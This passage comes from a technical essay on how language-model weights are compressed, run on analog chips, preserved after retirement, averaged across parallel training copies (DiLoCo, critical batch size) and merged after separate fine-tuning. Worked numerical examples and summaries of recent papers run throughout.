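| −0.46 | −4.6 | −5 | −0.50 | −0.04 |

If a block of 32 4-bit weights shares one 16-bit scale, each weight takes (32 × 4 + 16) / 32 = 4.5 bits. A model with 8 billion weights shrinks from 16 to 4.5 gigabytes, which is small enough for many laptops.

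A single very large weight can cause large rounding errors in the rest of its block. If a weight of 2.10 joined the block above, the scale would rise to 0.30, and the weight −0.12 would become zero, while 0.70 would become 0.60. Mixed-precision methods reduce such errors by using more bits for some parts of the network than for others. The version in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, uses about six bits for the most sensitive parts and three or four for the rest.

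In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how compression changes a model's answers. They compressed five small language models to several levels with llama.cpp and compared each compressed version with the 16-bit original, question by question. One of their tests, PIQA, has 1,838 questions about everyday physical tasks, each with two possible answers.

| Model | Format | Accuracy on PIQA | Answers that changed |
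|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16-bit | 77.3% | – |
| | 4-bit, mixed | 77.1% | 2.72% |
| | 4-bit, uniform | 77.2% | 4.08% |
| Mistral 7B | 16-bit | 78.8% | – |
| | 4-bit, mixed | 77.6% | 3.26% |
| | 4-bit, uniform | 76.9% | 4.08% |
| Teuken 7B | 16-bit | 68.9% | – |
| | 4-bit, mixed | 69.2% | 3.43% |
| | 4-bit, uniform | 68.7% | 4.84% |

With uniform 4-bit weights, Llama's accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points, or about two questions. But it changed its answer to about 75. Nearly as many answers must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the changes almost cancelled out. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) puts the relation in terms that amount to two short formulas, where N is the number of questions:

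change in accuracy = (newly right − newly wrong) / N

share of answers flipped = (newly right + newly wrong) / N

Two models with the same average score can get different questions right, and how much they can differ depends on that score. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models both score 60%, the share of questions that both answer correctly can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. If it is 20%, exactly one of the models is right on each of the remaining questions, which make up 80% of the test. The 4-bit models above are far from that extreme.

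Flips alone don't show that quantisation has harmed the model. A question on which the original was almost undecided can flip after a tiny disturbance, just as rounding changed "Queens" to "New". *Chinese Decision* (2026) tested a family of small models that choose among given options. Over 307,900 decisions, moving from 16 to 8 bits changed accuracy by at most 0.018 percentage points, although between 948 and 1,240 answers became wrong and a similar number became right. In a smaller test, the researchers kept the 16-bit weights and changed only the software that ran the model. This altered 0.83% of the model's first choices, exactly as many as changing the precision did.

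A better test for harm considers only the questions whose result changed. If the disturbance is neutral, about half of those should have become wrong. For Llama's 75 changed answers, we would expect chance to produce a split of about 38 to 37. Chance would be a very poor explanation if 60 of them had become wrong. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses McNemar's test, a standard statistical test built on this idea. The test detected an accuracy loss of only 0.79% after researchers had compressed a model's KV cache and its attention calculation. The probability that chance alone would produce such a lopsided result was about 1 in 60,000.

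Qamar and colleagues also measured how much of the probability for the next token moved from one option to another. For Llama, this was 5% with mixed 4-bit weights and 22% with uniform ones, although the two versions had almost the same accuracy and size. The measure is sensitive, but it doesn't reliably indicate damage either, since Mistral's probabilities moved by only 3% with uniform weights and it lost more accuracy than Llama did. Two of the smaller models revealed a weakness in the tests by answering "true" to every question in a yes-or-no set. They scored 62.2% at every level of compression, and no answer ever flipped.

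The loss also depends on the task. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B's score on an instruction-following test fell from 78.9% to 73.9% at 3-bit precision. Its scores on a common-sense test barely changed at any precision, while its scores on school maths problems varied with the exact format as well as the number of bits.

All copies of the same 4-bit file are still identical, so quantisation doesn't stop anyone from running thousands of them. It causes more trouble for learning. A weight change of +0.0015, like the average of the two copies' changes in Hinton's method, is far smaller than the 0.10 gap between neighbouring values in the example, so rounding would erase it every time. A developer who wants to keep training such a model needs to keep a more precise version, or add up small changes until their total is large enough to move a weight to its next value.

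### Weights as electrical conductances

A digital chip uses much of its energy moving weights from memory to the units that multiply them. An analog in-memory chip avoids this by multiplying where it stores the weights. Each memory cell holds one weight as a conductance, which determines how much current flows at a given voltage. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, so the current through each cell is its voltage times its conductance. The currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, which gives the weighted sum that a neural network needs.

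No two cells are quite alike, and a cell's conductance also varies over time, so chips loaded from the same file can end up running slightly different models. For example, with weights of 0.70, 0.31 and 0.12 and inputs of 1, 2 and 3, the correct sum is 1.68. One chip might hold the weights as 0.72, 0.30 and 0.11, which gives 1.65, and another might hold them as 0.69, 0.33 and 0.13, which gives 1.74.

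These errors can be serious for a language model. In 2025, researchers at IBM and ETH Zurich described "analog foundation models" based on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and the smallest Llama 3.2 model. As released, language models like these could not match ordinary 4-bit digital versions under the noise and limited precision of analog hardware. The researchers trained the two models further with simulated noise, so that they would still work when each weight was slightly off. They then performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit signals.

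Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*, improved this extra training by using a realistic but complicated model of the noise when computing outputs and leaving it out when computing gradients. Compared with standard training for noisy hardware, this lowered perplexity on text by 0.72 and made training 2.2 times as fast. Perplexity roughly measures how many tokens are plausible candidates for the next one under the model's predictions, so lower is better.

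Diffusion language models may need less protection from noise in their weights than ordinary language models do. An ordinary model can't take back a token it has written, so an error affects everything that follows. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, so it can postpone uncertain choices. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds in simulations and on a group of 16 analog chips. The diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise.

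These experiments count against the broadest reading of Hinton's claim that cheap analog computation is mortal, meaning that its knowledge can't leave the device. All of them start with weights trained on digital machines, and an engineer can write the same file of weights to any number of analog chips. Training with random noise makes the weights less dependent on one device, because they can't adapt to any particular error. If a chip breaks, the owner can program another from the file.

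Hinton's claim holds much better when the learning takes place on the chip. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) discusses retraining with the real hardware in the loop, which adapts the weights to the quirks of the chip that is running them. Copying those weights to another chip would lose some of the benefit. Repeated copying from chip to chip would be worse, because nothing removes the errors on the way. If each copy adds an independent error of 3% of a weight's range, the typical error after n copies is

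3% × √n

and it reaches 12% after 16 copies. Digital copying has no such limit, since each machine restores every bit to an exact zero or one.

The method in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) falls between these cases. It leaves a Llama model's original weights fixed on the analog chip and trains only LoRA weights, a small add-on, to suit both the new task and the hardware. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a typical add-on of rank 16 has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the number in the matrix. Analog cells can hold only a limited number of distinct values, so the method collects small updates and writes them once they are big enough. With these measures, the models predicted unseen text better under several kinds of noise. The original weights remain easy to copy, and only the add-on might be tied to one device.

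The method also uses backpropagation, which Hinton considers unsuitable for mortal hardware. An approximate model of the noisy calculation seems to be enough for backpropagation to work here. But Li and colleagues only adjusted a small add-on to a model that already had almost all the abilities it needed. Nobody has trained a large language model from scratch on analog chips, so Hinton's doubts about doing that are still reasonable.

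Hinton also expects analog hardware to save a great deal of energy, citing the brain, which uses 30 watts. Today's analog chips offer a smaller advantage. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, draws up to 700 watts and performs at most about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 2.8 trillion per watt. IBM reported in 2023 that an analog research chip with 64 cores reached 9.8 trillion per watt in its fast mode and 2.5 trillion in its more precise mode. The comparison isn't exact, because IBM used older manufacturing technology and a GPU rarely reaches its maximum. Still, most of the IBM chip's energy saving disappears when the model needs greater precision.

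A digital model can use less energy per word than a brain, since one machine serves many users at once. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, one GPU generated about 100,000 tokens in 26 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter model. At 700 watts, that is about 0.2 joules per token. A person who speaks 150 words a minute and whose brain runs on 30 watts uses 12 joules per word. The wattage of a single machine is therefore a poor guide to the energy needed to run many copies. The comparison doesn't show that digital computers think more efficiently, because the person is far more capable than that model and does much else while talking.

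### Bringing back a retired model

Hinton's example of a model that "comes back to life" from a tape requires the new hardware to run the same instructions, so somebody must have kept those as well as the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* illustrates how much there is to record. For gpt-oss-120b, it lists the weights, eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, the exact versions of two pieces of software, the number format for each part of the model, and the programs that interpret its reasoning and tool calls.

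Not all of this has to survive. Engineers can write new kernels for a new chip, at the price of small differences in rounding. Some other parts are very hard to reconstruct once they are gone:

| What to keep | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Weights in their original number format, with a checksum | The model is lost, or only a compressed version remains |
| A description of the network's layout, or the code | Nobody knows how to combine the numbers |
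| The converter between text and tokens | The model receives numbers that represent the wrong words |
| The formats for conversations and tool calls | Tool calls fail, as Kimi K2's did on vLLM |
| Settings and hidden instructions | The model may reason less or behave differently, as on Azure |
| Sample prompts with the original's token probabilities | Nobody can check whether the revived model is faithful |

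Engineers have to collect the samples from the original service while it is still running. They could then compare the revived model's probabilities with the recorded ones and look for differences larger than rounding normally causes. If they needed exactly the same text, they could have a modern computer imitate the old chip's arithmetic step by step. This would be slow, but it is possible in principle because digital arithmetic follows exact rules.

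In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, research on older systems and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep the record. The commitment doesn't mention the software that runs the models, though Anthropic says it wants to be able to make them available again.

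Storing a model's file is much cheaper than running the model as a service. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company still offers the model to paying users of its chatbot and to developers on request. It has not promised to do the same for its other models.

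Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the original pledge in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, but pointed out that it ends if the company does. He suggested that Anthropic also arrange for someone else to take over the weights in that case. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of his post proposed restarting old models from time to time, and noted that this might take a lot of work if the software they depend on is hard to reinstall. Regular restarts would reveal such problems while people who had worked on the model could still help fix them.

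## Copies that average their gradients during training

The averaging that Hinton describes is called data-parallel training. It is still the default way to train large language models, according to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). All the copies are the same when training ends, so the developer keeps one file.

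### One step with two copies

The copies begin each step with the same weights and the same optimiser state. Each copy computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The machines then exchange numbers until each holds the average of all the gradients, an operation called an all-reduce. Every copy feeds this average into its own optimiser. Since the optimisers have the same state and receive the same input, they update the weights identically, and the copies remain identical.

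The copies exchange gradients, whereas Hinton describes averaging weight changes. The two methods give the same result under the simple update rule (learning rate times gradient). But Adam rescales each gradient using running averages computed from past gradients, so averaging the copies' separate Adam updates would give slightly different weights from averaging their gradients first.

A model with a single weight is enough to check the arithmetic. It predicts y = wx, and its loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) is half the squared error:

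loss = ½(wx − y)²

gradient = x(wx − y)

Both copies start with w = 1. Copy A gets an example with x = 1 and y = 3, and copy B gets one with x = 2 and y = 2.

A: 1 × (1 − 3) = −2

B: 2 × (2 − 2) = 0

average: −1

A single machine with both examples in its batch would average the same two numbers and also get −1. The two copies have therefore learned what one machine would have learned from the pooled data, in about half the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight becomes 1.1 in both copies. In the next step the gradients are −1.9 and 0.4, because lowering the weight would now reduce the loss on B's example, and the average of −0.75 moves the weight to 1.175. The weight settles at 1.4, where the gradients are −1.6 and 1.6 and cancel. This weight gives the lowest average loss on the two examples.

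Now suppose that each copy first trains alone until it can't improve. A ends at w = 3 and B at w = 1, each with a loss of zero on its own example. Averaging their weights gives w = 2, which has an average loss of 1.25 on the two examples. The pooled optimum has a loss of 0.8 and the shared starting weight of 1 has a loss of 1.0, so averaging the trained copies has produced a worse model than the untrained one.

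The average is wrong because it counts the two results equally. B's error grows twice as fast as A's when the weight moves away from its optimum, so its squared error grows four times as fast. Counting B's result four times would give (3 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 1.4, the right answer. The gradients contain this information at every step, but it is missing from the two final weights.

Between these cases, the copies can take some number of steps alone, average their weights, and repeat this until the average stops changing. With a learning rate of 0.1, they settle here:

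| Steps between averages | Final weight | Average loss on both examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 1.98 | 1.22 |
| Until each copy has finished | 2.00 | 1.25 |

This is close to a worst case, because one weight can't fit both examples and each copy sees only one of them. A large model has billions of weights to adjust, and training on two large random samples of text changes them in much the same way. Experiments are needed to find out how long real copies can train separately.

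### Averaging every 500 steps

Developers have a strong reason to want longer intervals, because an all-reduce after every step moves a lot of data. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, with steps of 26 seconds. Data-parallel copies in different places needed a connection of 126.5 gigabits per second to spend half their time computing rather than waiting. When the copies exchanged data every 100 steps instead, 2 gigabits per second was enough.

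The best-known method for training with rare exchanges is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describe it as follows:

1. Every copy starts a round with the same weights, w_start, and has its own share of the data.
2. Each copy trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimiser (a variant of Adam).
3. Each copy subtracts its new weights from w_start, and the program averages these differences over all K copies.
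4. A second, "outer" optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update w_start. Every copy receives the new weights and begins the next round.

The average in the third step is

Δ = [(w_start − w₁) + … + (w_start − w_K)] / K

If the outer optimiser subtracted Δ from w_start, the result would be the average of the copies' weights, as in the table above. DiLoCo uses momentum instead, so part of each round's change carries over into the next, and the weights move faster in directions that recur across many rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked much better than plain averaging. With H = 1 and plain optimisers at both levels, the method is the same as data-parallel training. With a single round at the end, it merges finished models.

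Their main experiment began with a 150-million-parameter language model that had already trained for 24,000 steps. Eight DiLoCo copies trained it for another 64,000 steps each and exchanged weights every 500. The alternatives started from the same checkpoint:

| Further training | Time | Text and computing | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight data-parallel copies | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
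| Eight DiLoCo copies | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One copy, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The last row matters for Hinton's argument. Eight copies that trained in parallel and shared what they learned took one-eighth as long as a single copy that worked through the same amount of text one batch after another, but they learned slightly less. Each of the single copy's steps started from weights that already reflected all the earlier text, while the eight copies used much of their computation to find the same improvement at the same time.

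The copies trained surprisingly well on different data. Each copy received its own group of text, sorted by content, which should make the copies diverge as in the one-weight example. Perplexity was 15.02 with the grouped text and 15.08 with a random division. Less frequent exchanges made the results slightly worse, with perplexity 2.9% higher when the copies made an exchange every 1,000 steps than when they made one every 50.

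### Losses up to 10 billion parameters

A 150-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards, and a method that works at that size can fail at a larger one. Charles and colleagues therefore trained models of nine sizes, with an exchange between copies every 30 steps. Nearly all the models were trained on roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. Up to 2.4 billion parameters, they tuned the learning rates and batch sizes separately for each method, then used the trends to choose settings for the two largest models. The losses below are for text the models had not seen.

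| Parameters | Data-parallel | DiLoCo, 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

At 10 billion parameters, two copies that rarely communicated did slightly better than ordinary data-parallel training, and four did slightly worse. The four-copy model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of its loss, was 8.13, compared with 8.08 for the data-parallel model.

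A single DiLoCo copy, which has no other copies to average with, still beats ordinary data-parallel training at every model size, so that gain must come from the outer optimiser. This suggests a more modest reading of the two-copy result, which the paper presents as DiLoCo outperforming data-parallel training. Compared with the single copy, splitting the work among eight copies raised the loss by 4.0% at 35 million parameters and by 1.5% at 2.4 billion. The increase shrinks as models grow, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the method on much larger ones.

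### Copies in different cities

In DiLoCo's original form, every copy has to wait for the slowest one at each exchange. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper for ICML 2026, calls this exchange bandwidth-heavy and brittle. It lets copies agree only approximately, so they can do part of the averaging while they train. Its experiments used models with up to about a billion parameters.

Google tried a different remedy on larger models in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program holds the master weights, divided into 24 fragments, and updates one fragment at each step while the copies keep training. It can proceed once one copy has reported, but it waits briefly for others if there is time. Copies that have processed more text get more weight in the average.

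The brief wait was important. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's chips, which ran at different speeds. The model averaged 37.6% on a set of image tests when the program waited for all eight copies. The average was only 25.7% when the program took reports one at a time as they arrived, but 37.0% with the brief wait. Combining one copy's changes at a time evidently loses much of the benefit of averaging.

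The design is meant mainly to keep training going when chips fail. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. The team simulated such failures while training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The cluster spent 58% of its time on useful work with data-parallel training that could drop broken machines and continue, and 88% with eight decoupled copies. The models scored about the same on text, 69.7% and 69.8%. The announcement, Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), gives 27% for data-parallel training, which makes the contrast look much larger. That figure matches the paper's result for a cluster that must stop completely whenever a chip fails.

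Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation would have been. In the announcement's benchmark comparison, models trained by the new method averaged 64.1% and conventionally trained models averaged 64.4%.

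### Copies that belong to strangers

The largest of these experiments ran over the ordinary internet, with participants who could join or leave at any time and earned rewards for the computing they contributed. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each round had up to 20 contributors, 16.9 on average, and at least 70 participants took part at some point. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which is far more computing power than a personal computer has.

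The copies trained alone for 30 steps and then sent only a small part of what had changed. The program divided the weight changes into blocks of 4,096 and picked the 64 largest in each. It sent each of these as a 2-bit value with a 12-bit number for its position:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

Sending the whole block at 32 bits per value would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as much. The program added most of what a copy didn't send to the next round's changes, so a small change that kept recurring would eventually be large enough to send. The copies evidently need to exchange far less than the trillion bits Hinton mentions. With this compression, each round took 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were working about 94.5% of the time.

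Strangers can also send useless or harmful changes, which plain averaging would mix into everyone's model. Before accepting a contribution, a checking program could apply it to the model and test whether the loss on a small sample of text fell. To catch people who had copied somebody else's work, it also compared how much the contribution improved the model on the participant's assigned text and on other text. It rescaled the contributions so that an unusually large one couldn't dominate the average.

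| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the copies trained | Internet | One cluster | One cluster |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| Hard science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a controlled comparison, since the models learned from different text. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B is far behind the best models of 2026. The result is good evidence that copies can pool their learning over slow connections at this scale, but it can't show how much better the same model would have been if the same GPUs had been in one building. The smaller but controlled experiments of Charles and colleagues are a better guide to that.

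### The critical batch size

Each copy a developer adds makes the batch larger, unless each copy processes fewer examples. A larger batch gives a better estimate of the gradient, but better estimates eventually stop helping, and how soon they do determines how many copies are useful.

The true gradient is the average over all the text the model could learn from, and a batch gives an estimate of it. Making the batch four times as large halves the estimate's typical error. When the estimate is poor, the optimiser has to take short steps, so a larger batch allows longer ones. But the best direction changes as the weights move, so even with a perfect gradient, a step that is too long overshoots. Once the estimate is nearly exact, extra copies therefore add very little.

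McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. With a batch of size B, the best possible improvement from one step is

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + B_crit / B)

B_crit is the critical batch size, at which a step achieves half of what a step with a perfect gradient would. If each step achieves half as much, training takes twice as many steps, so the number of steps S needed to reach a given level of performance is

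S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

The number of examples E is the batch size times the number of steps. Multiplying the formula by B gives

E = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit), where E_min = S_min × B_crit

S_min is the number of steps with an unlimited batch, and E_min is the amount of data with a very small one. Nobody can have both. Suppose each copy processes one-hundredth of the critical batch at every step:

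| Copies | Batch size | Steps needed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 B_crit | 11 S_min | 1.1 E_min |
| 100 | B_crit | 2 S_min | 2 E_min |
| 1,000 | 10 B_crit | 1.1 S_min | 11 E_min |
| 10,000 | 100 B_crit | 1.01 S_min | 101 E_min |

Going from 10 copies to 100 makes training 5.5 times as fast for less than twice the data. Going from 100 to 1,000 cuts the steps only from 2 to 1.1 S_min but raises the data from 2 to 11 E_min. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 saves another 8% of the steps but takes more than nine times as much data. Hinton's example of 10,000 copies could therefore describe a very efficient training run or a very wasteful one, depending on how much data each copy processes per step and how large the critical batch is.

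McCandlish and colleagues found that the number of examples worth averaging in each training step ranged from tens of thousands for recognising photographs to millions of game moments for a system learning to play the video game Dota 2. They argue that rewards in a complicated game are a very noisy guide to which actions were good, so the program has to average over far more experience to work out how to improve. Large numbers of copies are therefore most useful on tasks where each piece of experience provides little information.

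### Newer measurements

The 2018 paper estimated the critical batch size from how much gradients differ between examples. This takes little compute, and OpenAI mentioned the measure in its report on GPT-3, but it depends on assumptions that don't hold for language models trained with Adam. Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), using two open models, OLMo 1B and 7B. They started short training runs with different batch sizes from each of several checkpoints, and looked for the largest batch that left the loss no more than 0.01 worse after 2 billion tokens. The gradient-based estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude.

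Merrill and colleagues also found that the limit changes during training. It starts near zero, because a random network first learns the same things from almost any text. It then rises quickly and levels off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens. This favors starting with small batches and enlarging them later. When the researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter model this way, it needed 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly lower loss.

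The number of copies a model can usefully train with seems to depend much more on the amount of training text than on the model's size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, tested models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The critical batch size grew when they trained the same model on more text, but barely changed when they made the model larger and kept the amount of text the same. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a newer formula. It also corrects a flaw in the 2018 formula, which implies that the best batch for learning from limited data is always a single example.

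*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) writes Zhang and colleagues' result as a rule for choosing batches, where D is the number of training tokens:

B_crit = 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens

| Training tokens | Critical batch | Steps at that batch size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.1 million tokens | 8,700 |
| 100 billion | 3.4 million | 30,000 |
| 1 trillion | 10 million | 100,000 |
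| 10 trillion | 30 million | 340,000 |

The last two rows are only a rough guide because they go far beyond the runs to which Zhang and colleagues fitted their results. Definitions of the critical batch size also vary. Zhang and colleagues set it where training takes 20% more steps than it would under perfect scaling, whereas the 2018 definition allows the data needed to double. Under the 2018 formula, a 20% excess occurs at a fifth of B_crit.

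Other recent results suggest that no single number will hold for every model. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) used a different optimisation method and 10.4 billion training tokens. Batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens all gave nearly the same loss, although the rule above would put the limit at about 1.2 million. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) studied models that predict what users of an online service will do next. The critical batch was about 570 by one measure of success and about a third of that by another.

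DiLoCo also raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Charles and colleagues found that the results of ordinary data-parallel training got worse quickly as the batch grew, while DiLoCo's were much more stable. From fitted trends, they estimated that for a 10-billion-parameter model, the best total batch for four DiLoCo copies would be about 4.6 times the best one for ordinary training. But in Douillard and colleagues' experiment with grouped text, 64 copies did no better than 16 despite using four times as much computing, with a perplexity of 14.96 compared with 14.91. The model was small, so it may also have had little left to learn.

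More copies let a developer train on more text in a given time, but they don't learn more from each example, and beyond the critical batch size they learn less. The number of copies worth having depends largely on the amount of text. Even with plenty of text, adding copies can't fully offset the extra training time. A developer training on a thousand times as much text could make good use of about 26 times as many copies, if the rule above held over that range, and the run would still take about 39 times as many steps.

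## Merging copies that were trained separately

DiLoCo's copies train alone for tens or hundreds of steps before they exchange what they have learned. A developer may want to train copies separately for much longer, with one team training a copy on mathematics for weeks while another trains a copy on programming. Merging then combines the finished copies into one set of weights without retraining on all the data. This often works well for large models, as long as the copies started from the same checkpoint, although in the one-weight example y = wx, averaging two finished copies gave a worse model than the untrained one.

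### Two networks that cancel out

A simple example is a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input x by its input weight, then outputs the product if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network multiplies each hidden unit's output by that unit's output weight and adds the two results.

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
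|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | −1, 1 | 2, 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

B is A with its two units in the opposite order, so both networks compute the same function. But averaging their weights produces a network that outputs zero for every input. Further training can't fix this. The hidden units always output zero, so changing the output weights has no effect, and standard software also assigns a gradient of zero to the input weights at this point.

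Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change what it computes, as long as each unit keeps its own weights. This property is called permutation symmetry. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and a layer of a large model has thousands of units. Networks with different random starting weights almost certainly end up with different orders, like the two bird networks with beak detectors at units 12 and 4,075. If someone swapped B's units back, averaging would work perfectly. Two real networks are harder to match because they also learn somewhat different features.

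### The straight line between two models

Fine-tuning starts from a model whose features already have their places. If unit 12 detects beaks in the checkpoint, it will probably still detect beaks in every copy that someone fine-tunes from it. To test whether two copies can be averaged, researchers measure the loss along the straight line between their weights:

w(t) = (1 − t) × w_A + t × w_B

At t = 0 this is copy A, at t = 1 it is copy B, and at t = ½ it is their average. The copies have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays about as low along the whole line as at its ends. Networks A and B above don't have it, because the dead network lies halfway between them.

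According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), this idea began with the finding that separately trained networks are often connected by curved paths along which the loss hardly changes. This was surprising but didn't help with averaging, because the average of two networks lies on the straight line between them. Other researchers then found straight paths of this kind between small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues studied larger image networks in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), which *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits with the term "linear mode connectivity". They found that two copies that shared the first epochs of training (passes through the training data) and were then trained separately were still connected by such a straight path.

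Language models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint share far more than a few epochs of training, which helps to explain why merging them works. They can still become too different to average well if fine-tuning goes on too long. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained copies of three small Qwen models in five subjects and saved them at between 25% and 500% of the training length that was best for each copy on its own. Plain averages got much worse once the copies had overfitted, or begun to learn accidental details of their training examples. Merging methods that discard part of each copy's changes worked best with copies trained well past that point.

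### Adding what two copies learned

A task vector is the list of changes that fine-tuning has made to a model's weights:

v = w_fine-tuned − w_start

To merge K copies, a developer multiplies each task vector by a chosen factor and adds the results to the starting weights:

w_merged = w_start + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_K v_K

Here is an example with three weights and two copies:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
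|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Maths copy | 0.56 | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| Programming copy | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Maths task vector | +0.06 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Programming task vector | 0 | +0.08 | −0.06 |
| Start plus both vectors | 0.56 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Average of the two copies | 0.53 | −0.16 | 0.09 |

Each of the first two weights was changed by only one copy, so adding both vectors preserves those changes in full, while averaging keeps half of each. The changes to the third weight conflict, because maths training raised it and programming training lowered it. The merged weight ends up below its starting value.

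Several methods are designed to reduce such conflicts. TIES drops the smallest changes, determines whether the copies' remaining changes mostly raise or lower each weight, and ignores those in the other direction. In the example, it would lower the third weight to 0.04 and discard the maths copy's change to it. DARE, as *Expert Merging* (2025) describes it, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it keeps one change in five, it multiplies each remaining change by five. Changes from different copies are then less likely to fall on the same weights.

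Two copies can change the same weights without working against each other. Suppose one task vector is (0.3, 0.4) and the other is (0.4, −0.3). Then

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.3) = 0

The vectors are at right angles, so moving the model along one doesn't move it along the other. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that copies trained on different tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated everyday apps, had changed many of the same weights, but in directions nearly at right angles. On the benchmark's main measure, the merged model did about as well as a model trained on all the tasks together, and methods designed to avoid conflicts did no better than plain merging. However, the test was too small to detect a difference of one or two tasks, and all the tasks came from a single benchmark.

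Conflicts do more damage in other cases, and *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) tries to prevent them before merging by training each specialist (a copy fine-tuned for one subject) a little further. Each specialist learns to keep its own answers in its subject and give the original model's answers in the others. A programming specialist, for example, learns to answer medical questions as the original model would. The training needs sample questions from each subject but no correct answers. With language models, this improved on the best other methods tested by up to 2.9%.

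### Command A

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, used merging to build Command A, a commercial language model with 111 billion parameters. *Command A* (2025) explains that the company first trained one general model to follow instructions. It then trained six copies separately, one each on programming, maths, safety, many languages, long texts, and retrieval, which means answering questions from documents the model has looked up. Cohere merged the six, trained six new specialists from the result with reinforcement learning or on pairs of better and worse answers, and merged those too. A final stage, called polishing, improved the model's style.

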